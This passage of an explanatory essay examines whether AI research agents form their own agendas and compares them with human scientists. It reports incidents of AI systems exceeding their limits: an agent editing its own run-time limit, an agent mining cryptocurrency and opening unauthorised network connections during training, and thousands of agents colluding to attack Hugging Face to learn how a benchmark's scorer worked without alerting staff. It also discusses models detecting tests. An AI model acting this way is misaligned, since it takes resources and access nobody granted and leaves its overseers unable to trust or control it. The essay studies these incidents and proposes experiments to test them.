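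A career explanation fits other evidence better. Scientists want posts, prizes and the respect of their colleagues, and a large laboratory helps them get all three. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists on how much extra pay they would want in exchange for giving up publishing. Those who valued publishing mainly because it helped them in the job market asked for less than those who valued it as a way to advance knowledge, and some would have given it up for nothing. Both motives therefore exist, and they lead scientists to make different choices.

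The remaining explanation is the rules of funding. If funders award money by competition, a scientist who doesn't compete has no laboratory, whatever their motives. An interviewee in Statecraft's *What's wrong with NIH grants* recalls that the NIH funded about 60 per cent of applications in the late 1940s and 1950s, and calls the present system "hyper-competitive". Azoulay and colleagues note that cautious review panels lead researchers to submit many applications, which takes time away from research. Scientists with Howard Hughes funding submitted fewer applications than similar scientists without it, which suggests that the rules account for much of the effort scientists put into seeking money.

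In people these explanations are hard to separate, because the cycle of credit connects them. A scientist who cares only about the answer still needs recognition to win the grant that pays for the experiment. A scientist who wants a prestigious post may be vain or may have no other way to get a better microscope.

An AI scientist can need resources without having career motives. If the battery system has an open-ended goal, more synthesis runs help it for the same reason that more telescope time helps an astronomer. Career motives don't follow from having a research question. Developers could add something like them by training a system on praise, and a language model might imitate ambition it learned from human writing, but neither is necessary for doing research.

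The competitive rules would apply to AI systems only if people recreated them. Suppose the battery laboratory uses two AI systems and divides next quarter's 100 runs in proportion to the number of promising compounds each one reports. If one reports six and the other four, they get 60 and 40 runs. The first system could raise its share to 69 runs by adding three doubtful compounds to its list. Staff could remove this reward for exaggeration by dividing the runs equally or by counting only compounds that an outside laboratory had confirmed.

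### Where the analogy fails

Some of the remaining differences make an AI scientist with an open-ended goal more worrying than a human one, and others make it easier to control.

| | Human scientist | AI scientist | Compared with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Peers, funders and the law | Mostly what its operators set up | More worrying |
| Working time | Tires, ages and retires | Works as long as it has computing power | More worrying |
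| Other commitments | Family, friends, teaching, a sense of right and wrong | Only what training has produced | More worrying |
| Adding researchers | Takes years of training | Takes another copy and the power to run it | More worrying |
| Career | Usually wants one | Developers can leave it out | Easier to control |
| Changing the question | Costs millions in expected funding | May take one instruction | Easier to control |
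| Stopping | Ends people's jobs | Ends a program | Easier to control |

An AI scientist's ability to copy itself matters most for the resource argument. A Howard Hughes scientist typically leads 10 to 25 people and, with ten times the money, would need years to recruit and train enough staff to use it well. An AI scientist could use more computing power to run more copies of itself almost at once. It therefore has a stronger reason to want computing power than a human has to want a larger budget, at least for work it can do entirely on computers. In the battery laboratory, 1,000 copies would still have to share 100 synthesis runs.

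Two of the advantages in the table depend on the system's design. A new instruction will redirect a system that takes its goal from its instructions, but not necessarily one that has learned a goal in training. Ending a program is easy only if the system has no copies elsewhere and doesn't resist.

The checks on human scientists are also less independent than they look. The legal scholar Bloomfield argues that research funders govern through money, data and prestige, and tend to encourage scientists to regulate themselves and shield them from outside oversight. Ginexi writes in *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?* that the principle that scientists decide what the NIH funds is undergoing fundamental restructuring. Self-regulation among people relies on rival groups who want to find each other's mistakes. An AI scientist whose reviewers were copies of itself would have no such rivals, and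 the copies would probably share its errors.

Leaving career motives out of an AI has a drawback too. Capecchi was free to ignore his reviewers for four years partly because the NIH could refuse to renew his grant, and he cared about that. A scientist who plans to retire next year has much less to fear from a bad review. An AI with no stake in its future funding would be equally hard to discipline this way, so its operators would have to limit what it can do while it works. An AI with an open-ended research goal would respond to the threat because it needs the next grant to continue, but the same need gives it a reason to look for funding that its operators can't withdraw.

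## How research agents have treated limits on time, compute and access

AI agents have used time, computing power and access that nobody gave them. In three documented cases, people had set the task or built the process that set it, which suggests that a system can exceed a limit without having a research agenda of its own. Only one case involved a system built to do science. The others involved an agent being trained to write software and a large group of agents taking a computer-security test.

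### More time for an experiment

The AI Scientist, a 2024 machine-learning system, proposes ideas related to starting code that a user supplies, so people set its topic. Its developers let it run code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and limited each execution to two hours. In one week it produced hundreds of papers.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collect 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including what the developers saw when experiments ran into that limit. In one run, the system could have made its code faster but instead edited its run settings, raising the limit from two hours to four. In another, it changed a script in a way that made the script restart itself endlessly and crash. The developers say such attempts happened occasionally, without giving a rate, and that they are easy to spot and fix at present levels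 of ability. (Jeff Clune worked on both the system and the collection.)

The AI Scientist had some choice of question, since it picked an idea within its topic and designed the experiment that overran. A different idea might never have reached the time limit. But the extra two hours were a means to finish that experiment, and the system would have been in the same position if a person had assigned it the same experiment. In the battery laboratory, the equivalent would be a system that takes 110 runs to finish a study limited to 100, which is much less ambitious than buying equipment for future studies.

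### Mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an AI agent that writes software and operates other programs, on Alibaba's cloud service. The cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several training runs, and the developers found from their training records that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

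ROME probed the internal network and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside address. It also used some of the processors provided for its training to mine cryptocurrency, which raised costs and exposed the developers to legal risk.

ROME worked on bounded tasks that it had not chosen. Its developers had built a pipeline in which other AI agents turned material from public software projects into exercises, each with a written specification and automatic tests. According to the developers, no prompt included instructions for the mining or the connection, and no task required either.

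*Let It Flow* calls the agent's cryptocurrency mining an "instrumental side effect" of using tools under reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. The phrase is puzzling, because something instrumental serves a goal, and the paper names no goal that the mining served. The mining looks like a clear case of resource-seeking, though the case would be stronger if the agent had tried to spend the proceeds, which the paper doesn't report. The agent may instead have reproduced something common in the text it had learned from while trying out many actions during training. The published account gives neither the number of episodes nor the agent's reasoning during them, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

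### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of security tasks. Each agent was meant to work alone, and some ran for days. An agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions said that any other approach would fail.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. Investigators from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal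 research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

OpenAI had already tightened one limit. Days earlier, heavy agent activity had caused an outage in a shared internal system, and staff began a security investigation. They paused several evaluations while they dealt with a weakness that had let agents gain administrator access to the system. They also replaced the system with a fresh copy, which erased the messages agents had left there. They approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again.

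METR judges that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer for the ExploitGym benchmark worked. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be broken through the specified weakness, although they did not intend this. Agents with impossible tasks had worked out the correct flags, but they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that the scorer would check their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags.

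The evidence on motives comes from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed their written reasoning and found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR did not have time to check this classification in detail, and the investigators noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, some of which were copies of itself.

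People set all of these tasks and gave each an end point and a budget. The access was at least meant to help agents pass them, though agents often had only a vague hope of finding something useful. No agent can reach the end point of an impossible task, so until the budget ran out, there was always more to gain by continuing. This accidentally made the first premise of the resource argument true, that the goal is never complete. A bounded task therefore prevents this problem only if the system can finish it, or can finish by reporting that it can't be done.

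Within these tasks, the agents ran something very like a research programme. One agent with a large budget sent out hundreds of assignments, dividing the work among agents that studied the targets, the records and the grading process. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. An agent pursuing only its own score would seldom do that, although some of these agents reasoned that they had little chance of passing anyway. The agents did choose some of their own questions, but these were subsidiary, so a rule that people must choose the main question would not have applied to them.

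Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their instructions. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched some 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that did so. One agent did refuse to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the other agents, not the staff, for consent. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering, meaning manipulation of a person to gain access, and the first agent seems to have obeyed.

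### Why agents exceed limits

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) traces these behaviours to the way developers train language models. A model first learns to imitate text written by people pursuing goals, so the patterns it learns carry those goals. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, tool use and ability to please human raters. This makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and after training the model continues to behave as if rewards were still coming.

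The result, on this account, is a system that searches for actions likely to achieve its goals, some of which nobody wrote down. Such a system will tend to try to stay in operation and gain control over its surroundings as a means to those goals, and human writing is full of examples for it to imitate. Agents with overlapping goals will tend to cooperate for similar reasons. Bengio and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on the Predictor, call the root cause "learned implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not specify.

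Bengio presents these ideas as hypotheses and says words such as "seek" are shorthand for a mechanism. He expects the behaviour to worsen as models become more capable, unless developers change their training methods. His explanation supports his own proposal, Scientist AI, which avoids both kinds of training.

METR gives more weight to circumstances. An impossible task leads an agent to look widely for ways to cheat. In this case the tasks also led agents to a system they all shared, and their numbers and budgets allowed ambitious joint projects. This account doesn't contradict Bengio, because the investigators had agreed not to study how the behaviour arose in training. But it suggests that removing broken tasks and isolating agents properly would be an easier remedy.

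Impossible tasks are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the targets, at least 6,000 would have had an impossible task, but only about 1,200 agents joined the message board. Some of the others may have cheated alone or never found the board, but an impossible task evidently did not lead every agent to join the attack.

Dharna and colleagues argue that people leave many constraints unstated because another person would respect them, whereas an AI agent is bound only by the constraints built into its environment. One of their examples is a much simpler system, a program trained by reinforcement learning to control the plasma in a Swiss fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. After the physicists asked the researchers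 not to do this again, the researchers removed those coils from the program's control and retrained it, and it still succeeded.

That controller had learned nothing from human writing, so a system can use a resource in unintended ways without imitating human ambition. The example does not contradict the reinforcement-learning half of Bengio's explanation. It resembles the AI Scientist case, where the time limit was a setting the system could edit, more than the Hugging Face attack, where the agents' instructions stated the rule and many agents knew they were breaking it.

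Developers could test these explanations against each other. If reinforcement learning is the main cause, later checkpoints of the same model from that training should exceed limits more often than earlier ones on the same tasks. If circumstances matter most, the rate should drop sharply when every task is solvable.

### Isolating the choice of question

In all three cases, people had set the general task or built the pipeline that set it, so a system can exceed its limits without setting its own agenda. A system that picked its own question might still overrun more often, or it might overrun less often because it picked something it could finish. We can't tell which from these incidents, because none includes a comparison with the same system working on a question from a different source.

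An experiment could make that comparison with one model, one set of tools and one budget. The obvious version has people set the question in half the runs and lets the system set it in the other half. But the questions would then differ too, and a system might overrun simply because it had picked a harder one. A third group of runs solves this problem:

- **Assigned:** researchers write the question.
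- **Chosen:** the system writes its own question in the same field and then works on it.
- **Handed over:** a fresh copy of the system receives a question from the chosen group, word for word, as an assignment from staff.

The chosen and handed-over runs have the same questions, so a difference between them would come from the act of choosing. A difference between the assigned and handed-over runs would come from the kind of question the system prefers. The budget should start once the question is fixed, because otherwise the chosen group would use part of it on choosing.

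In each run, the researchers would count attempts to exceed the budget separately from requests for a larger one, because a laboratory wants its system to ask openly. The system would therefore need a proper way to ask, and every group would get the same reply. The environment would be simulated, so that it could record an overrun without giving access to anything real. An overrun after a refusal would be the most worrying result. Half the runs in each group should have a budget too small to finish the work, since the Hugging Face case suggests that agents behave differently when they can't succeed.

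The experiment would have to be large. If 5 per cent of handed-over runs overrun and choosing the question doubles the rate to 10 per cent, researchers would need about 430 runs in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Three groups of that size, at 14 hours per run as in Fujimura's study, would take about 18,000 hours of agent time, though the runs could be done in parallel. Fujimura's five runs, whose records show no permission requests, are far too few to reveal a rare behaviour. Even if one run in ten overran, five runs would contain no overrun 59 per cent of the time.

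Some models can also detect when they are being tested. Dharna and colleagues report that Claude 3 Opus, when asked to find a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents, responded that someone had probably planted it to check whether the model was paying attention. A model that detected that an experiment was testing whether it kept to a budget might comply for that reason alone, so the limit would have to look like an ordinary laboratory rule.

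A 14-hour run also leaves little time for resources gained early to be worth the effort of getting them, so if the three groups behaved alike, the result would be weak evidence about a system that chooses its own questions for a year.

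## What AI systems study when they choose the question

A research system with its own agenda should return to the same topics when people reword its instructions. If its topics change with the wording, the agenda comes largely from the people who wrote the instructions, or from the text the model learned from. Fujimura's experiment gives some evidence on this, because its records include the questions the agent considered and dropped as well as the five it studied.

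### How the instructions shaped the topics

Before freezing the system for those five runs, Fujimura developed it over 13 trial runs and revised the instructions between them. In the first run, the instructions named no field and gave no method for choosing a question. The agent listed two candidates, picked a variant of the birthday problem (how likely two people in a group are to share a birthday) and finished in about 12 minutes, although it had three hours. For the next nine runs, Fujimura set the field to computer science, and small changes in wording came with large changes in what the agent proposed. The table shows five of the 13 runs.

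| What the instructions said about the area | Model | Candidate questions | Study chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | gpt-6-sol | 2 of 2 about mathematics | A birthday problem |
| Computer science, with "AI-era problems" welcome | Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 of 16 about AI or tools for AI agents | Errors in the editing tools of coding agents |
| Computer science, for readers who are future AI research agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | 16 of 19 about the behaviour of AI models or research practice | Whether AI agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
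| Computer science, for researchers and practitioners | gpt-6.1-sol | 11 of 15 about computer systems | Document retrieval |
| No field, with a hint about societal problems and open data | gpt-6.1-sol | 14 of 15 about societal problems | PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, in drinking water |

The largest shift came in the last row, the run with the hint. That run used the same model and environment as the two before it, but none of its 15 candidates matched any of theirs. Fujimura added the hint and dropped the restriction to computer science at the same time, so we can't tell which change mattered.

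In the tenth run, 7 of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or the removal of duplicate data. The instructions had set storage limits on the run itself. Fujimura concluded that the agent seemed to be taking its topics from its own working conditions, and then told it not to derive topics from its limits. One explanation is that the text about storage limits made storage a likely topic, which is simpler than supposing that the system was preoccupied with its lack of resources. The same model had also chosen a caching problem in the second run, so its training may have contributed.

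The choice of model seems to matter too. In two later runs with the same instructions about the area, almost all candidates from both models were about societal problems. The instructions were in Japanese throughout development, but this affected the choice of subject only for Claude Opus 5.5. Fourteen of its 15 candidates used Japanese institutions and data, and none of gpt-6.1-sol's did.

None of these comparisons was controlled. Fujimura changed other parts of the instructions between runs, sometimes changed the model as well, and sorted the candidates into categories without an independent check. The shifts are so large that the wording seems very likely to have had some effect, but how much any single sentence mattered is unknown.

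### Five runs and 77 questions

For the five final runs, Fujimura gave the agent a procedure for finding a question:

1. The agent writes down the first three questions that come to mind. It may keep them, but can give them at most 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness.
2. It lists at least six computing technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later, and restates each one as a general capability. It then looks for fields outside computer science where that capability would let somebody make a judgement they couldn't make before, and writes at least 12 questions.
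3. It puts each question through six checks, and revises or discards those that fail. One check is whether the study could do without the new technology, and another is whether the answer simply follows from definitions.
4. It searches for earlier work on the best five questions, runs short feasibility tests on the best three, and scores every candidate from 1 to 5 on seven criteria.
5. It sends the best five, without their scores, to a different model for criticism.
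6. It picks the question with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

The agent makes all these judgements itself, and no software enforces them. The third step also requires that any judgement an AI makes in the study can be checked against public data. In the battery laboratory, this would rule out asking whether a language model can predict which electrolyte recipes will fail, because few laboratories publish their failures.

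The five runs produced 77 candidates, all about society or the environment. The largest groups were the environment (17), disasters and water (14), and food and agriculture (12). The topics varied, but the same material recurred across runs. In all five, the agent listed AlphaEarth, a 2025 dataset that summarises satellite images of each place on Earth as a string of numbers, and four of the five chosen studies used it. In every run, the first "obvious" candidate was about heat. The last two studies both used the US National Wetlands Inventory.

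Fujimura thinks the procedure partly explains this convergence, because few recent technologies have both public outputs and public data to check them against. The rest would come from the model, but all five runs used the same model.

The outside critic raised 21 to 26 points per run, which changed how the agent made its comparisons and measurements but never which question it chose. Bisht and colleagues argue that criticism and re-ranking can only select among ideas the underlying model has already produced. These runs are consistent with that claim but test it weakly, because Fujimura's rules barred the agent from adopting or rejecting a candidate based on the critic's rankings or new topics.

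Fujimura had two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, each review all five final papers twice. Gemini's quality scores averaged 5.4 out of 10 and Muse's 4.1. Gemini placed all five papers at the level of a workshop, which is easier to get into than a conference's main programme, and Muse was less sure. For novelty, the two gave 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. This is a poor result for questions the agent had selected partly for novelty and unpredictability. Either its candidates included nothing better, or it couldn't recognise the better ones.

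Five runs is a small sample, and no person has yet evaluated the papers. The reviewing models knew that an AI system had written them. Fujimura discloses having planned to exclude the pilot run, then deciding to count it after seeing three later results.

People also had less control over the agenda than "a human set the area" suggests, because an AI system helped write the instructions that steered the research agent towards its topics. During development, Claude Opus 5.5 acted as a manager that assessed each run, and its assessments led to the next version of the instructions, which Fujimura approved.

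### Many agents with broad themes

In a much larger study, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for 12 weeks, and the agents wrote 936 papers. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, an online platform for discussing research, led the work. Times Higher Education reports that people chose broad themes, such as how to train language models further after their initial training, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. The agents talked in 229 chat rooms they had created.

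According to Times Higher Education, 89 per cent of human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, against 20 per cent of the agents' papers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) gives the human figure as 90 per cent and limits it to continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. The researchers compared 125 agent studies with 166 papers accepted by major conferences.

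Conference reviewers tend to reject papers without a clear contribution, so the human papers had already been filtered for newness, whereas the agents simply posted their studies to a shared server. The gap between 90 and 20 per cent therefore probably overstates the difference between what people and agents choose to study, although filtering alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Maier also reports that when people and agents had asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others in the field could use.

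The researchers also compared 202 agent papers from across the study with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the texts with authorship hidden. The human papers scored only 0.39 points out of 10 higher on novelty and 0.30 higher on significance, while the agent papers scored about two points higher on experimental rigour. These ratings deserve little weight, because the researchers tested 21 set-ups in which a model judges papers from the text alone, and all of them failed a simple check with scrambled words.

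The agents covered about as many topics as people did, but without human direction they clustered around small models and minor variations on existing tests. This may be partly because people set the hardware and budgets, and small models are cheap to run. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores also crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and agents from the same model family shared blind spots.

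### Asking several models instead of one

In their "hypothesis hivemind" experiment, Bisht and colleagues tested whether a laboratory could get more varied ideas by consulting models from several companies. They gave 12 models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, a set of 102 papers, 50 from a workshop on AI for materials and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. Each model read each paper in full and proposed a new hypothesis that would extend it, repeating this 10 times per paper.

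The researchers used another model to turn each hypothesis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then computed the cosine similarity of each pair. This is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as the meanings diverge. On the materials papers, pairs of hypotheses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, and pairs from different companies' models averaged 0.64, so switching companies made little difference. Pairs about different papers averaged only 0.39, which suggests that the measure responds to meaning.

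The researchers also calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. For two hypotheses with similarity *s*, it is

exp(−*a* ln *a* − *b* ln *b*), where *a* = (1 + *s*)/2 and *b* = (1 − *s*)/2.

The score reflects how many distinct hypotheses a set contains. Two identical hypotheses score 1 and two unrelated ones score 2, while a pair with a similarity of 0.72 scores 1.50 and a pair with 0.64 scores 1.60. Ten hypotheses about a materials paper scored 2.9 when they all came from one model and 3.6 when they came from 10 different models. For the biology papers, the corresponding scores were 2.6 and 3.1. For comparison, 10 hypotheses about 10 different materials papers scored 6.5.

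If a thousand battery laboratories all preferred garnet electrolytes because they used the same AI system, switching to a mixture of systems would probably help less than they hoped. Bisht and colleagues raise this concern about electrolyte research, where much of the published literature covers a few familiar families of materials.

They suspect the cause is training on human preferences, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that raters like. Raters tend to like familiar ideas. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it, because it doesn't compare the same model before and after such training. Models that learned from much the same text might converge even without it.

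The prompt may also have contributed to the repetition. It required a hypothesis grounded in a gap or open question that the paper identified, and most papers identify only a few. Ten human experts given the same instruction might also have repeated one another, but the experiment had no human group. The experiment shows that consulting more models adds little variety, but it can't show that models' hypotheses vary less than scientists' do.

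### What scientists think of AI ideas

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, to assess ideas that language models had derived from their own papers. Thousands took part. The study left out arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and computer science, because its papers make up so much of the text that models learn from.

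An idea negates a paper if it proposes that the paper's claim is wrong. Suppose a paper argues that grain boundaries make a garnet conduct badly. A model might propose testing the same explanation in a second garnet, whereas a sceptical colleague might propose that moisture on the surface caused the result. Much scientific progress starts with ideas that negate earlier work. Researchers know the weaknesses of their own papers well, but they may also be harder to impress with an extension they have already thought of.

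Bao and colleagues also found that simple automated judges failed as substitutes for the scientists. This makes the quality ratings in the two studies of research agents less reliable, because both used models as reviewers. Nobody yet has a large set of human ratings for questions that agents chose and then investigated.

### Narrowing when people choose

Some of this pattern appears even when people pick the topics. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million natural science papers from several eras of AI. Scientists who used AI tools published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 per cent fall in the range of topics that scientists studied collectively, and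 a 22 per cent fall in how much they engaged with one another's work.

The figures for individuals probably reflect both the effect of the tools and differences between the scientists who adopt them, since ambitious or well-funded scientists may have tried them first. The fall in topics is more relevant here. Hao and colleagues attribute it to a shift towards areas with the most data, because AI tools work best there.

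Fujimura's agents also moved towards well-documented data, though nobody told them to study wetlands. Scientists using AI tools and agents free to choose their own questions are both drawn to problems with plentiful data, so the agents' convergence is weak evidence that they have tastes of their own. But it does suggest that letting agents choose the question could strengthen a trend that began while people were still choosing.

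### Thin agency or a passing weakness

One reading is that systems choose narrowly because training and prompts determine what they choose, so the choice involves little agency. The development runs support this reading best. Myers estimates that redirecting human scientists takes millions of dollars in expected funding, while one or two sentences in the prompt accompanied a complete change of topic by Fujimura's agent. The comparison somewhat favors the scientists, because they had already spent years on their topics and the agent started each run with no prior work.

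This reading is incomplete, however, because consultants also change topic when a client changes the brief, and they are agents. A system with no attachment to any topic could still pursue an assigned one with great persistence, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Topic choice is therefore evidence about where an agenda comes from, but much weaker evidence about how a system will behave once it has one.

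The other interpretation is that narrow choices are a temporary weakness of current models. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do, but the tests it cites used models from 2024 and 2025. It also describes an experiment in which reviewers judged a language model's ideas to be more novel but less feasible than researchers' ideas. The novelty advantage disappeared when experts carried out the ideas.

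Models may therefore be better at producing unusual ideas than at telling which of them will work. A test described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* supports this. The researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars of credit and six days. The agents proposed directions that expert reviewers found impressive, then quickly rejected them because of tests on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within a day and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although the researchers had encouraged them to use it. This is the opposite of seeking more resources, and it looks like poor judgement, which better training might well improve.

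There is little evidence so far that newer models choose better questions. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports gaps in "scientific taste" in a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. More than a year later, reviewers still gave the papers from gpt-6.1-sol low marks for novelty, although the two projects used different procedures and judges. The researchers who ran the 936-agent study expect stronger models to fix many coding errors, but think original questions still depend on people. Bisht and colleagues are more pessimistic about scale, because a larger model trained towards the same consensus would probably repeat that consensus more fluently.

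The two readings are compatible, since training may cause the narrowness and developers may be able to change the training. Better questions wouldn't settle whether a system has agency, because it could become excellent at spotting important problems and still have no preference about which ones it studies. We need separate tests for the quality of a system's choices and for any attachment to them.

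To test whether the models' weakness in question quality is temporary, researchers could run Fujimura's instructions unchanged on successive generations of models and give human scientists the same brief, time limit and budget. Human experts would then rate all the questions without knowing their source. If the weakness is temporary, the gap between people and models should shrink with each generation. If the gap stays the same while the models' coding improves, training on consensus becomes a more likely cause. Researchers could test that cause directly by repeating the hivemind experiment on one model before and after preference training, with a group of scientists for comparison.

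Testing whether a system is attached to a topic takes a different experiment. In the battery laboratory, staff could give 50 fresh copies of a system the brief "find a better solid electrolyte", give another 50 the same brief in different words, and ask a third group for cheaper energy storage. If rewording changes the topics as much as the new brief does, the choices depend on incidental wording. If only the new brief changes them, the system is following what staff asked for. If garnet electrolytes dominate in all three groups, the system has a bias towards them, which might just be a habit from training.

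Staff could then check that a copy rates the two families as equally promising and offer it 40 extra runs if it switches to sulfides. A copy that chose garnets only out of habit would have no reason to refuse. If copies regularly turned down the extra runs to stay with garnets, that would be the first good evidence that the system had a research agenda of its own.

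## Search against a fixed evaluator in mathematics and algorithms

Some AI systems make discoveries without choosing the question. People write the problem as an evaluator, a program that scores any candidate solution, and the system searches for candidates with higher scores. It decides what to try next, often many thousands of times with nobody watching, but it doesn't decide what counts as success. Such systems help show how much agency comes from self-direction alone.

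### How the search works

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) set the pattern. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe a loop that works roughly like this:

1. A person writes the evaluator and a simple starting program. Most of the program is usually a fixed skeleton, with one short function open to change.
2. The system runs the starting program, scores the result and puts the program in a store.
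3. It draws two programs from the store, favouring short ones with high scores, and shows them to a language model with the better one last.
4. The model writes a further version of the function.
5. The system runs this version within limits on time and memory. It discards programs that crash or give invalid answers, and stores the rest with their scores.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until people stop the search.

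The language model's weights stay fixed during the search, so all the progress is in the store of programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model as a source of varied programs with "occasionally interesting ideas", and the evaluator removes the bad programs. Their reported results typically took about a million samples from the model.

The store has several "islands", groups of programs that evolve separately. Now and then the system deletes the programs on the worse half of the islands and restarts each of those islands with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. This stops the whole search from settling on variations of one early idea.

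### Two rounds of a packing search

One of FunSearch's test problems was online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and a rule must put each into a bin before the next appears, using as few bins as possible. Assigning jobs to computers is a similar problem. FunSearch started from a standard rule called best fit, which puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it.

As a small example, suppose each bin holds 10 units, and the evaluator runs every rule on two lists of items, 5, 3, 5, 7 and 5, 4, 5, 6. It scores each rule by the total number of bins used, and lower is better. On the first list, best fit puts the 5 and the 3 together, which leaves a gap of 2 units that nothing fills. The second 5 needs a new bin, and so does the 7.

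| Round | Rule for placing an item | Bins, first list | Bins, second list | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Fullest bin with room | 3 | 3 | 6 | Stored |
| 1 | Emptiest bin, counting unused ones | 4 | 4 | 8 | Stored |
| 1 | Fullest bin with room, unless that leaves a gap of 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Stored, best so far |
| 2 | Fullest bin, whether or not it has room | – | – | – | Invalid, discarded |
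| 2 | Fullest bin with room, unless that leaves a gap of 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Stored, new best |

In round 2, the model receives the starting rule and the better rule from round 1, and only has to extend the difference between them. Nobody gave the system the idea that small gaps are wasteful. Each list adds up to 20 units, so two bins per list is the best possible score.

FunSearch's real rules used much the same idea. They put an item in the fullest bin only when the fit was very tight, and otherwise left a larger space that a later item might fill. On simulated lists of 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 0.03 per cent more for FunSearch's rule.

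The winning rule in the miniature is good only for lists like those two. If many items were 1 or 2 units, they would fill the small gaps, and best fit might do better. Whoever picks the test lists therefore strongly influences which rule the search finds.

### What these searches have found

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line, chosen from a grid with three positions along each dimension, where lines that leave one side of the grid continue from the other. Mathematicians want to find the largest possible cap set. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496. FunSearch started with a function that gave every point the same priority, which produces a cap set of 256 points, and found one of 512.

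People still changed the direction partway through. On a related problem, the researchers read one of the evolved programs, noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike, and restricted the next search to sets with that symmetry. This raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow from 2.2180 to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years. The upper bound is still much higher, at 2.756.

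AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, works on whole files of code instead of one short function (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). It needs thousands of samples from the model where FunSearch needed millions, and its evaluators can run for hours. The division of labour is the same, and a diagram in the paper summarises it as "Human defines 'What?'" and "AlphaEvolve figures out 'How?'"

AlphaEvolve's headline result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and beat that answer on about 20 per cent.

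In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that these results matter much. He points out that one complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the new method could need up to 144 multiplications for matrices of real numbers. Another result raised the number of equal spheres known to fit around a central one in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593, but the proven upper limit is 868. Davis also complains that Google named only the problems on which AlphaEvolve improved the record, and did not publish how much human time and computing the work took.

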